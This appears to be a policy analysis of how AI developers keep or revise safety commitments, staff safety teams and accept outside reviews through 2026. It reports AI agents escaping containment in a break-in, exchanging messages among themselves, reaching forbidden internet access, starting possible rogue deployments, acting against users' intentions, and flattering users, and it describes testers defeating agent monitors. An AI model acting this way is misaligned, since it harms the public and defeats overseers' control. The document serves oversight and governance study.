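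On either reading, OpenAI needed good evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Such evidence could have met the requirement even as the critics understand it, because the framework lists "lack of autonomous capability" as one acceptable way to show that a model is safe from misalignment. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on the judgment of its staff, including the Safety Advisory Group. Meanwhile, a US government testing centre had seen the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours, which falls short of carrying out a whole attack unaided but makes long-range autonomy harder to rule out.

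Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI treated two risks inconsistently. It could not rule out the worst case for either hacking ability or autonomy, yet it assumed the worst for hacking and assumed that autonomy was absent. The assumption about hacking led to safeguards that OpenAI had already prepared, while the assumption about autonomy spared it from safeguards that it did not yet have. OpenAI admitted that its monitoring of internal use checked actions only afterwards and would not have met the standard.

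OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months and believed the results showed little sign of misalignment. It also published the facts that its critics used against it. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had broken its framework, but warned that penalties in such a case would punish a company for making good commitments and being honest about missing them.

The argument returned after the Hugging Face break-in in July. The models involved had reportedly worked without human direction for days, which made it much harder to say that OpenAI's systems lacked long-range autonomy. In a second article for Fortune, Nolan reported that several experts thought the models had also reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, agreed but accepted that the wording of the threshold left room for dispute.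 The threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the ones used in the break-in were serious enough. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold. The company first rated a model, Astra, "Critical" in September.

Other companies have argued that a rule did not apply to a particular model. xAI's framework ruled out releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. Gallagher writes that a week after publishing it, the company released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit was not meant for coding models. In February 2026 Google released an improved version of a reasoning system without publishing new risk tests. It said that the tests of an older model covered the new version, and that it had run additional tests. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project's side of these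 disputes. But xAI's case shows the value of a numerical limit, because anyone could see that the model had exceeded it and xAI had to defend the exception openly.

### Telling learning from retreat

Companies should revise their frameworks as they learn, because a threshold written in 2023 may measure the wrong ability and a safeguard that looked essential may do little. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. They noted that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat unless companies publish their changes and the reasons for them.

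Timing is the easiest thing to check. A company has less to gain from relaxing a rule months before any model nears its limit than from relaxing it on the day of a release. OpenAI published its narrower reading of its commitment together with the model that benefited from it. A dated internal document from 2025 that used the same reading would largely dispel the suspicion that OpenAI invented it for that release. Anthropic's decision to narrow its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 raises a similar question.

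A company's reasons for changing a commitment also matter. If it has learned something about the danger, it can usually point to an experiment, an incident or a failed safeguard. Anthropic's explanation was partly of this kind, because Karnofsky described how the old policy affected people's judgment. But the remark about competitors "blazing ahead" concerns the competitive disadvantage of keeping the commitment, and is no reason to think that the danger had become smaller or the protections less necessary.

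When a company changes a threshold, a useful record would also list the models that the old threshold would have delayed and say what happened with them. If these models caused no trouble, the old threshold may have been too strict. The record should include both loosened and tightened rules, since a company that is learning will sometimes find that it had been too relaxed. For example, OpenAI's decision to extend monitoring after the July break-in was a tightening that followed clear evidence.

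Anthropic already publishes part of the record needed to compare its commitments with its actions. Its website has the earlier versions of its policy and marked-up comparisons for the three revisions made between April and May 2026. It lists no comparison for version 3.0, which made the largest change, although that document includes a changelog. The policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. Outside review would add to this record, but someone has to request it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, may request a review of the company's risk reports. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

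OpenAI's next revision of its safety framework will be a harder test of its written commitments. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached "Critical". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that it was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, when Astra was already close to that level. The existing text requires OpenAI to halt development only until it has "specified" adequate safeguards, so the company can end the halt by writing a standard it considers sufficient. It would be writing that standard when it had an expensive model to release.

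Both companies have also separated their voluntary promises from their legal duties. According to Gallagher, Anthropic wrote a thinner document for California's law and kept its more detailed policy voluntary. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its own document for legal requirements and kept the *Preparedness Framework* for practices that go further. Companies have practical reasons to do this, since they may hesitate to experiment with ambitious safeguards if every missed target could bring a fine. But a future dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex could then concern a promise that no regulator can enforce.

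## What staff say and what became of internal safety teams

A safety framework works only if someone runs the tests, notices when a result looks wrong and tells the company's leaders. At the leading developers, internal safety teams do this. They can examine a model every day during training, whereas outside reviewers usually see it when it is nearly finished. This lets them spot problems early, as an OpenAI team did in May 2026 when it noticed a model exchanging messages with others. They can also change the design, for example by repairing a grader or closing a network connection, before doing so would delay a product.

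Some safety teams, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, can only advise. Others may have the right to a written answer or the power to hold a model back until it meets set requirements. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed giving its head of safety a veto over major training runs. But a company's leaders appoint safety staff, pay them and decide how much computing power they get, so leaders can weaken a safety team without formally taking away its powers.

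### OpenAI's safety teams since 2023

OpenAI has repeatedly closed or reorganised the teams that handled its most serious risks. The dates below come mainly from two 2026 articles in The Next Web, *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* and *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Founded the Superalignment team and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power |
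| May 2024 | Dissolved Superalignment after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left |
| October 2024 | Disbanded the AGI Readiness team when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
| February 2026 | Disbanded the Mission Alignment team after 16 months and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist" |
| July 2026 | Placed its safety teams under a vice-president who also oversees research; the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left |
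| End of July 2026 | Divided the Preparedness team's work among existing teams |

OpenAI's Superalignment team was looking for ways to control AI far more capable than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by 2023, spread over four years. According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation, the team received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware. The team lasted less than a year, so a slow start could explain part of the gap. OpenAI could show how much computing power the team received, and when, by publishing its records.

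Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. By August, he said, only about 16 remained. He thought those who left were "individually giving up". Since he had left months earlier, he must have relied partly on former colleagues for the August figure.

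OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed protections against it. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, shortly after the Hugging Face break-in became public. OpenAI told The Next Web that it had not disbanded the team, but both accounts describe much the same arrangement, in which separate senior researchers handle subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI added that they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job, but The Next Web pointed out that no single team now looks at all the risks together.

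Safety work can continue after a company closes the team that did it. OpenAI assessed Astra's hacking ability and slowed its development in August, within weeks of dividing the Preparedness team. To tell whether safety work had shrunk, outsiders would need to know how many people did it before and after each change, how much computing power they had, and how often they delayed a project.

Departures are also hard to interpret. An article in Lawfare argued that it should cause alarm when people who take AI risk seriously leave OpenAI, because they are giving up perhaps the best place to reduce that risk. But people can also leave for a better place to do the same work. Leike, for example, joined Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) quotes an unnamed source who described the summer 2026 departures as an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders, though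 those departures included sales and operations executives as well as safety staff.

Departures are more informative when people explain them. Leike wrote in 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Brundage, who later co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, was less critical of OpenAI in particular. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports Brundage's view that the interests of AI companies and society differ, and that companies have more reason to cut corners when nobody can verify how safe they are. He also said that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could publish.

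### The case for placing safety staff inside research

OpenAI's leaders presented the 2026 changes as a way to give safety staff more influence. *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026) reported a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Chen wanted safety staff to help shape models and launch decisions earlier. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes a similar argument from the company's president, Greg Brockman, who promised "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

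This argument has some merit. Engineers may never act on a separate team's warnings, and the team may learn about a design only when it has become hard to change. Closer contact might have helped OpenAI's leaders understand the messages between models that a team noticed in May.

The drawback is a loss of independence. Under the July arrangement, the head of safety reports to Mia Glaese, who is responsible for both research and safety. Someone with both jobs has to weigh visible progress on a model against a risk that nobody can measure well. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, this is a reason to separate such tasks. Boeing's engineers also worked closely with the people designing the aircraft, and many still felt pressure from the company.

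OpenAI could seat safety staff beside the engineers and have someone outside research decide the safety staff's pay and promotion. Safety staff would learn about problems early, and their careers would not depend on the head of a delayed project. A veto would also be more credible if the person holding it did not report to the executive whose work it could stop.

### Accounts of pressure in 2026

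In August 2026 an unnamed source told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among OpenAI's staff that the company was not focused enough, according to Calcalist. Staff also described frustration and burnout as OpenAI competed with Anthropic and prepared to go public. None of these remarks included an example of a safety decision that changed as a result. Leike told the Financial Times that OpenAI was neglecting safety in favour of products, but he had left two years earlier and worked for a competitor, so he had no first-hand view of OpenAI's decisions that summer.

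The New York Times published a more specific account on 29 September. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the article's opening, which describes emails from two employees to top executives. The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

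The employees were anonymous, but they described their own experience, and reporters saw messages supporting it. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not run its usual monitors on the tests that led to the break-in. If the employees' account is accurate, it is direct evidence that a release schedule affected a containment decision. OpenAI's technical report contains no such evidence. It is less clear whether the employees were worried about the tests that led to the break-in, and the executives may have had reasons to think the danger was small.

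Senator Richard Blumenthal had already written to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September. He wrote that the company appeared to put performance and profit ahead of public safety (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). He asked it to list all incidents in which its models had escaped containment and to reply by 24 September. The letter also repeats an OpenAI employee's remark to Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while", but does not independently confirm it. OpenAI's own record of forbidden internet access in late May supports the remark. Blumenthal was also promoting his own bill to require independent audits.

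### Three dismissals and the protection of staff who speak

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, one of the outside groups examining it. A week later the three published a four-page letter. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, which advises OpenAI's board, and to two other internal bodies.

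Each also described what OpenAI had told them. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang said that OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it.

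OpenAI replied that all three dismissed employees had broken clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It shared an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". The same leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continued work with outside researchers. Forlini (2026) noted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company had not disclosed its specific reasons for the dismissals.

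The three former employees are good witnesses to what their managers told them, but they cannot know everything the managers considered. OpenAI has the records of what the managers considered, but it also has an interest in defending itself, so outsiders have no firm basis for deciding who is right. Even justified dismissals could discourage other staff from talking to outside evaluators, especially if nobody knows exactly which conversations broke the rules. OpenAI could reduce that effect by publishing clear limits on what staff may share.

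Staff had asked for better protection two years earlier. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former employees of AI companies warned of risks ranging from greater inequality to human extinction. They wanted an anonymous way to report risks to a company's board, to regulators and to an independent body. Eleven of them came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, which also noted that they gave few details of what they had seen. That may be because of confidentiality agreements, which the signatories said prevented them from voicing their concerns.

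California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can investigate. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law does not list outside evaluators among the permitted recipients, so it may do little for an employee dismissed over conversations with a group such as METR.

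The testimony varies greatly in how well other evidence supports it.

| Claim | Witness | Named | First-hand | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI put products before safety, 2024 | Leike | Yes | Yes | Reports of the computing Superalignment received |
| About half the AGI safety staff left in 2024 | Kokotajlo | Yes | Partly | Some public resignations |
| Executives put the schedule before better monitoring | Two employees | No | Yes | Emails seen by reporters; OpenAI's admission that tests lacked monitors |
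| Similar incidents preceded the break-in | One employee | No | Unclear | OpenAI's record for May 2026 |
| OpenAI objected to contact with outside groups | Korbak and Balesni | Yes | Yes, for what managers told them | Nothing in writing, according to Korbak |

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, employees of several competing developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research, so that the option would be available later. They did not ask any company to slow down at the time, as Nolan (2026) emphasised in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 signatures by 2 August.

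The signatories wrote that each company was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its progress. They included decision-makers such as Amodei and Kaplan at Anthropic, and Chen and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki at OpenAI. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". OpenAI's pauses in August and September later showed that a company can briefly stop some work on its own.

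The letter is good evidence that senior people at these companies see competition as an obstacle to caution, because they said so under their own names. It also suggests that many would welcome a limit that applied to everyone. But signing was easier than giving up a launch, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts such support even from a company that would refuse to slow down alone.

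The signatures are a poor measure of what most employees think. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) relays an unofficial calculation that divided the early signatures by the companies' headcounts on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The rest may have disagreed, not seen the letter or preferred to stay silent. Many supporters signed anonymously. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from 28 July, counted 267 anonymous signatures out of 1,134.

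A survey of a random sample of staff would be more informative, but nobody appears to have published one about commercial pressure on safety decisions at the leading AI developers. Boeing asked its engineering representatives about undue pressure in a 2016 survey, and an outside body could ask AI staff the same question. It would need to protect their identities and publish how many refused to answer, because those who fear retaliation may be the least willing to take part.

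Public testimony overrepresents people with strong views. Employees who resign in protest may have seen the worst decisions or simply be more worried than their colleagues. Those who stay may be better informed about recent work, but they have jobs and often shares to protect. Neither group is likely to publicise an ordinary case in which a manager listened to a warning and delayed a test. Testimony can therefore show that pressure affected a decision, but not how often this happens or what the company would have done otherwise.

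Jacob Coxon, who had signed the letter while at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 after three years working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model, at Anthropic and OpenAI. His resignation drew far more attention than most. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that his resignation letter drew more than 100 million views within days. New York's city council then invited him to a hearing, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Coxon knows first-hand how developers make models more capable, but his warning that people could lose control of AI is a forecast, and readers have to judge it by the reasons he gives.

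### Boards and trusts that can overrule managers

If managers reject a warning, safety staff may be able to appeal to the board. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. According to Tech Brew, directors alleged that he had misrepresented facts and deceived them about safety protocols. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees, many of whom had a financial interest in it, threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. Most of the directors who had opposed him then left the board. They had the formal authority to dismiss him, but they could not keep the company together without him.

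An earlier safeguard may have been weaker than it looked. OpenAI's charter promised that the company would stop competing with another developer that was closer to building AGI safely and would help it. Tech Brew reports that Amodei, then at OpenAI, considered this promise his most important safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft could veto a merger with such a developer. This account comes from Amodei's own notes, but he now runs OpenAI's main competitor.

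In September 2024 OpenAI said its Safety and Security Committee could delay a model's release until the company had addressed safety concerns. Outsiders know little about how the committee uses this power. In his letter, Blumenthal asked when the committee had learned of the 2026 break-ins and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. A committee that rarely intervenes might be overseeing a careful company, or it might receive information too late. Its minutes or a published list of its decisions would help outsiders tell which is true.

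Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no financial stake in the company could elect some of its directors. In May 2025, the trust appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. Appointing directors can change a company's priorities over years, but it cannot immediately stop a dangerous training run. The trust also has the more direct power to request an outside review, but it did not request one for Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

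Google DeepMind has relied on internal councils, including one on AGI safety led by its co-founder Shane Legg. Members who work for the company bring technical knowledge and can act early, but they depend on the company for their careers, unlike the members of Anthropic's trust.

### An internal auditor who reports to the board

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose internal audit as a way to give boards better information. Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work. They would report directly to the board and work separately from the product and safety teams whose controls they examine. A chief audit executive would draw up a plan of the areas to check, and the board would approve it.

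Auditors would work at three levels. At the model level, they would check whether tests measure dangerous abilities correctly and whether safeguards block harmful answers. At the system level, they would examine access controls, monitoring and emergency response. At the governance level, they would ask whether the right people make decisions with the right information, and whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Gomez and colleagues warn against relying on the governance level alone. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had written procedures for handling security risks but had not fixed known weaknesses.

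The company could employ the auditors, hire an outside firm or do both. Gomez and colleagues think doing both strikes the best balance. Employees know the systems and can see secrets that a company would hesitate to share, while outside specialists add skills and independence. Anyone who helped design a safeguard should wait some time before auditing it.

High-risk areas would normally get an audit every year, with extra ones after serious incidents. Auditors could also complete a limited review of an unexpected problem in six to eight weeks, or run automated checks continuously. These timescales determine which of OpenAI's reported failures an auditor could have caught.

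| Reported failure | Would an internal audit have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Superalignment received too little computing | Very likely, by comparing the promise with usage records |
| Hacking tests ran without the usual monitors | Probably, if the plan covered them or the employees' warnings led to a review |
| OpenAI resumed tests on 7 July, two days after finding a breach | Unlikely, because even a quick review takes weeks |
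| The automatic shutdown failed in September | Possibly, if auditors had already tested it under realistic conditions |
| The GPT-4o update made the model flatter users | Unlikely, because OpenAI had no suitable test, though auditors might have asked why it overruled its testers |

An audit would help most with gaps that last for months. Continuous checks could catch some faster failures, such as a test running without a monitor, but someone would still have to respond to the alert. A developer would also need to give the auditors technical access, which creates another way for secrets to leak.

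The board could still accept a risk that the auditors reported. Gomez and colleagues also acknowledge that outsiders may distrust an assessment by the company's own employees. Even so, a separate reporting line would have changed who received the two OpenAI employees' warnings. The employees wrote to executives who wanted the models released on time. An auditor could have looked into the missing monitoring and reported the result to directors who were not managing the release.

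## What outside reviewers of AI developers have been able to do

An internal auditor reports to the developer's own board, and the public may never learn what the board heard. An outside reviewer can also inform the public. How far people should trust outside reviewers depends on who chose them, who paid them, what they could see, who could edit their report, and what had to happen after a bad finding. In the Gujarat experiment, a new way of choosing and paying auditors, combined with repeat checks, cut false reports sharply. In 2026, AI developers showed outsiders much more than before, but they still decided who reviewed them and what to do about the results.

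### METR's money and its need for access

METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, has done many of the most detailed reviews. It studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. METR takes no money from AI companies, so no developer can punish a harsh report by cancelling a fee. It also refuses donations that employees of the leading developers make or direct. Foundations, individuals and the UK government's AI Security Institute support it. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

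A developer can still refuse access. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023. Developers cooperated in 12 of them, and the other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models that anyone could download. Without permission, METR has to wait until a model is public, and by then the developer has already decided how to contain it during training.

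*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from reviewing Anthropic. METR also developed an early version of the idea behind safety frameworks, so it sometimes judges companies against a kind of document it helped invent.

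### The Frontier Risk Report of May 2026

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes as it works. They also told METR how their staff used and monitored the models and how fast the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

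The review covered each company's internal use of AI from 16 February to 16 March. Because it did not depend on a product launch, it could cover models that customers might never see.

METR asked whether agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly have started a small one, but could not have made it highly resistant to the companies' security and monitoring. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially more resistant within months. The report also documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

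The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considered this a real improvement on earlier arrangements. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made only minor edits in response. But a company could leave without announcement at any point before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public details about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.

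METR acknowledged that depending on the companies' goodwill affected its report. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims, though it said these were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Readers therefore cannot learn from such a report which developer is the most careless.

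The findings did not oblige anyone to act. Two months after the report appeared, OpenAI ran its hacking tests without its usual monitors. METR had not examined those tests, so OpenAI did not ignore a specific warning about them. But a general warning from a well-informed outsider, written with OpenAI's cooperation, was not enough to keep the usual monitors in place. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a commentary on the report, argued that Congress should require such evaluations.

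### Six days at OpenAI

On 28 July 2026 METR published a proposal for how independent researchers should investigate incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. The next day it agreed with OpenAI on terms for an actual investigation, which were much narrower than the proposal. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported the results in August. Wijk and Cotra worked for METR, and Greenblatt was chief scientist of Redwood Research. OpenAI did not pay them.

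| What METR proposed | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, over three visits |
| The ability to run every model involved | One of the two; OpenAI said the main model was unavailable even to its own researchers |
| Complete transcripts of the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of the relevant activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
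| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, because training was out of scope |
| A judgment on whether the company's fixes would work | Nothing, because the fixes were out of scope |

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the signs of trouble in May and the part of the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. None covered why staff let a test continue on 27 June or restarted testing on 7 July. The investigation therefore covers the models' conduct in detail but contains almost nothing about the safety-critical design choices OpenAI's employees made, or whether the release schedule influenced those choices.

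Within these limits, the investigators added a good deal. They estimated that about 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another and that about 700 took part in the attack. The main research model accounted for roughly 95% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. The investigators traced part of the problem to the test's design, since its creators estimated that 30–40% of the target programs could not be broken into in the permitted way. They also found that the records were not fully reliable, which matters to anyone who uses logs to oversee an AI system. About 7% of the transcripts were false in places, and the investigators could not rule out further errors that were harder to spot.

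Their work also shows how much a review can depend on what the company hands over first. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later invited the team back twice and provided nearly 1,200 more, some of which overlapped with the first set. The investigators checked the larger collection by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the source of each one. They then substantially revised their report. If the review had ended after two days, they would have published a less complete report without knowing how much was missing.

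Wijk and colleagues received no payment from OpenAI for the review, but they used about $400,000 of its computing credits for free. METR could have paid for these itself with less than 1% of the money it had recently raised. A harder problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol, itself under investigation, did most of the reading. The investigators made spot checks and found errors, but often had to accept the model's analysis. They noticed no lies but were not confident they would have caught one. Without AI, they could not have covered so much material in the time they had. A longer investigation could have used a different model to check Sol's work.

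OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but it could not stop the investigators from describing the general scope and terms of their work. They wrote that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims.

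The investigation's limited scope is defensible, because METR had recognised in its proposal that a narrow first inquiry could establish basic facts quickly, and this one took less than a month. But a quick inquiry should lead to a fuller one, and the terms did not commit OpenAI to that. Good access also depended on helpful employees such as Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact, whom OpenAI later dismissed.

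### Desks inside Anthropic

Outside reviewers can publicly challenge a developer's risk assessment, as METR did with Anthropic's. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a very low risk that its models could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The evidence included a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence, including its own tests, had since become available. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report. METR published its original criticism alongside an updated version so readers could see what had changed.

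In October Anthropic went further and gave METR "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received desks, company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, but it decides what falls into those categories. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess, and also names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

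Two reviews published within weeks of each other show that a right to edit does not reveal how much a company will remove.

| Review of Anthropic | What the company could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment section of its August risk report (October 2026) | Block publication or remove any part | Removed nothing |
| Effect of AI on its research speed (November 2026) | Remove any non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

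The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had worse formal terms than the November assessment. But it contained fewer secrets because it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks for the November assessment. A company will want to remove more from a review when the reviewer has seen more.

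METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is sensible, and METR had won the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Yet readers still cannot check the main result. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Much of the evidence that could help readers choose within that range is confidential, so they have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement only as far as METR is independent.

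In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but disagreed with the company about its early warning threshold, which METR thought the models had plausibly crossed. An internal team might have reached the same view without the public hearing of it. METR could publish its view, though it had no power to make Anthropic treat the threshold as crossed.

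Reviewers have had the clearest practical effect when they attacked a safeguard directly. METR's list of updates describes two such exercises, each lasting three weeks. In the first, reported in March 2026, a METR employee tried to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor agents. In the second, reported in October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee did the same at OpenAI. The testers found new weaknesses in both exercises. A company has good reason to fix a specific weakness it has just been shown, because the danger is hard to dispute and the repair usually costs less than delaying a model.

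### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and tries to break their safeguards. The British government funds it and sets its priorities, so a developer cannot replace it with a more lenient reviewer. But the institute is not a regulator. It has generally tested unreleased models by agreement with their developers, and it cannot block a release.

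Developers have acted on government findings. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI wrote that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. US government testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. These were specific faults that were fairly easy to fix, so they do not show what a developer would do if government testers recommended stopping a major training run.

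Government and nonprofit testers are not always independent of each other. The institute helps fund METR and partners with it, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected testers.

Reviewers can also create danger. In July 2026 a model that the institute was testing acted against the interests of a real software project, although the institute reported that no harm resulted. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. Attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed METR's systems, including through an access point that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Every organisation that receives a powerful model or a developer's secrets also needs strong containment and security.

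### Four levels of assurance

A headline such as "independent experts found no serious problem" could describe three weeks of testing or three years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such reviews. At a higher level, the auditor takes less on trust, so the conclusion deserves more confidence. That conclusion can be good or bad, so a higher level does not mean that the company is safer.

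| Level | Time and access | Would detect | Would not detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of one system and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in written policies | Abilities that need skilled prompting; practices that differ from the documents; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more; partial access to models' internals, records of decisions and incidents, interviews across the company | Carelessness; selective reporting of good test results; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems in areas nobody sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
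| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and the right to examine any decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
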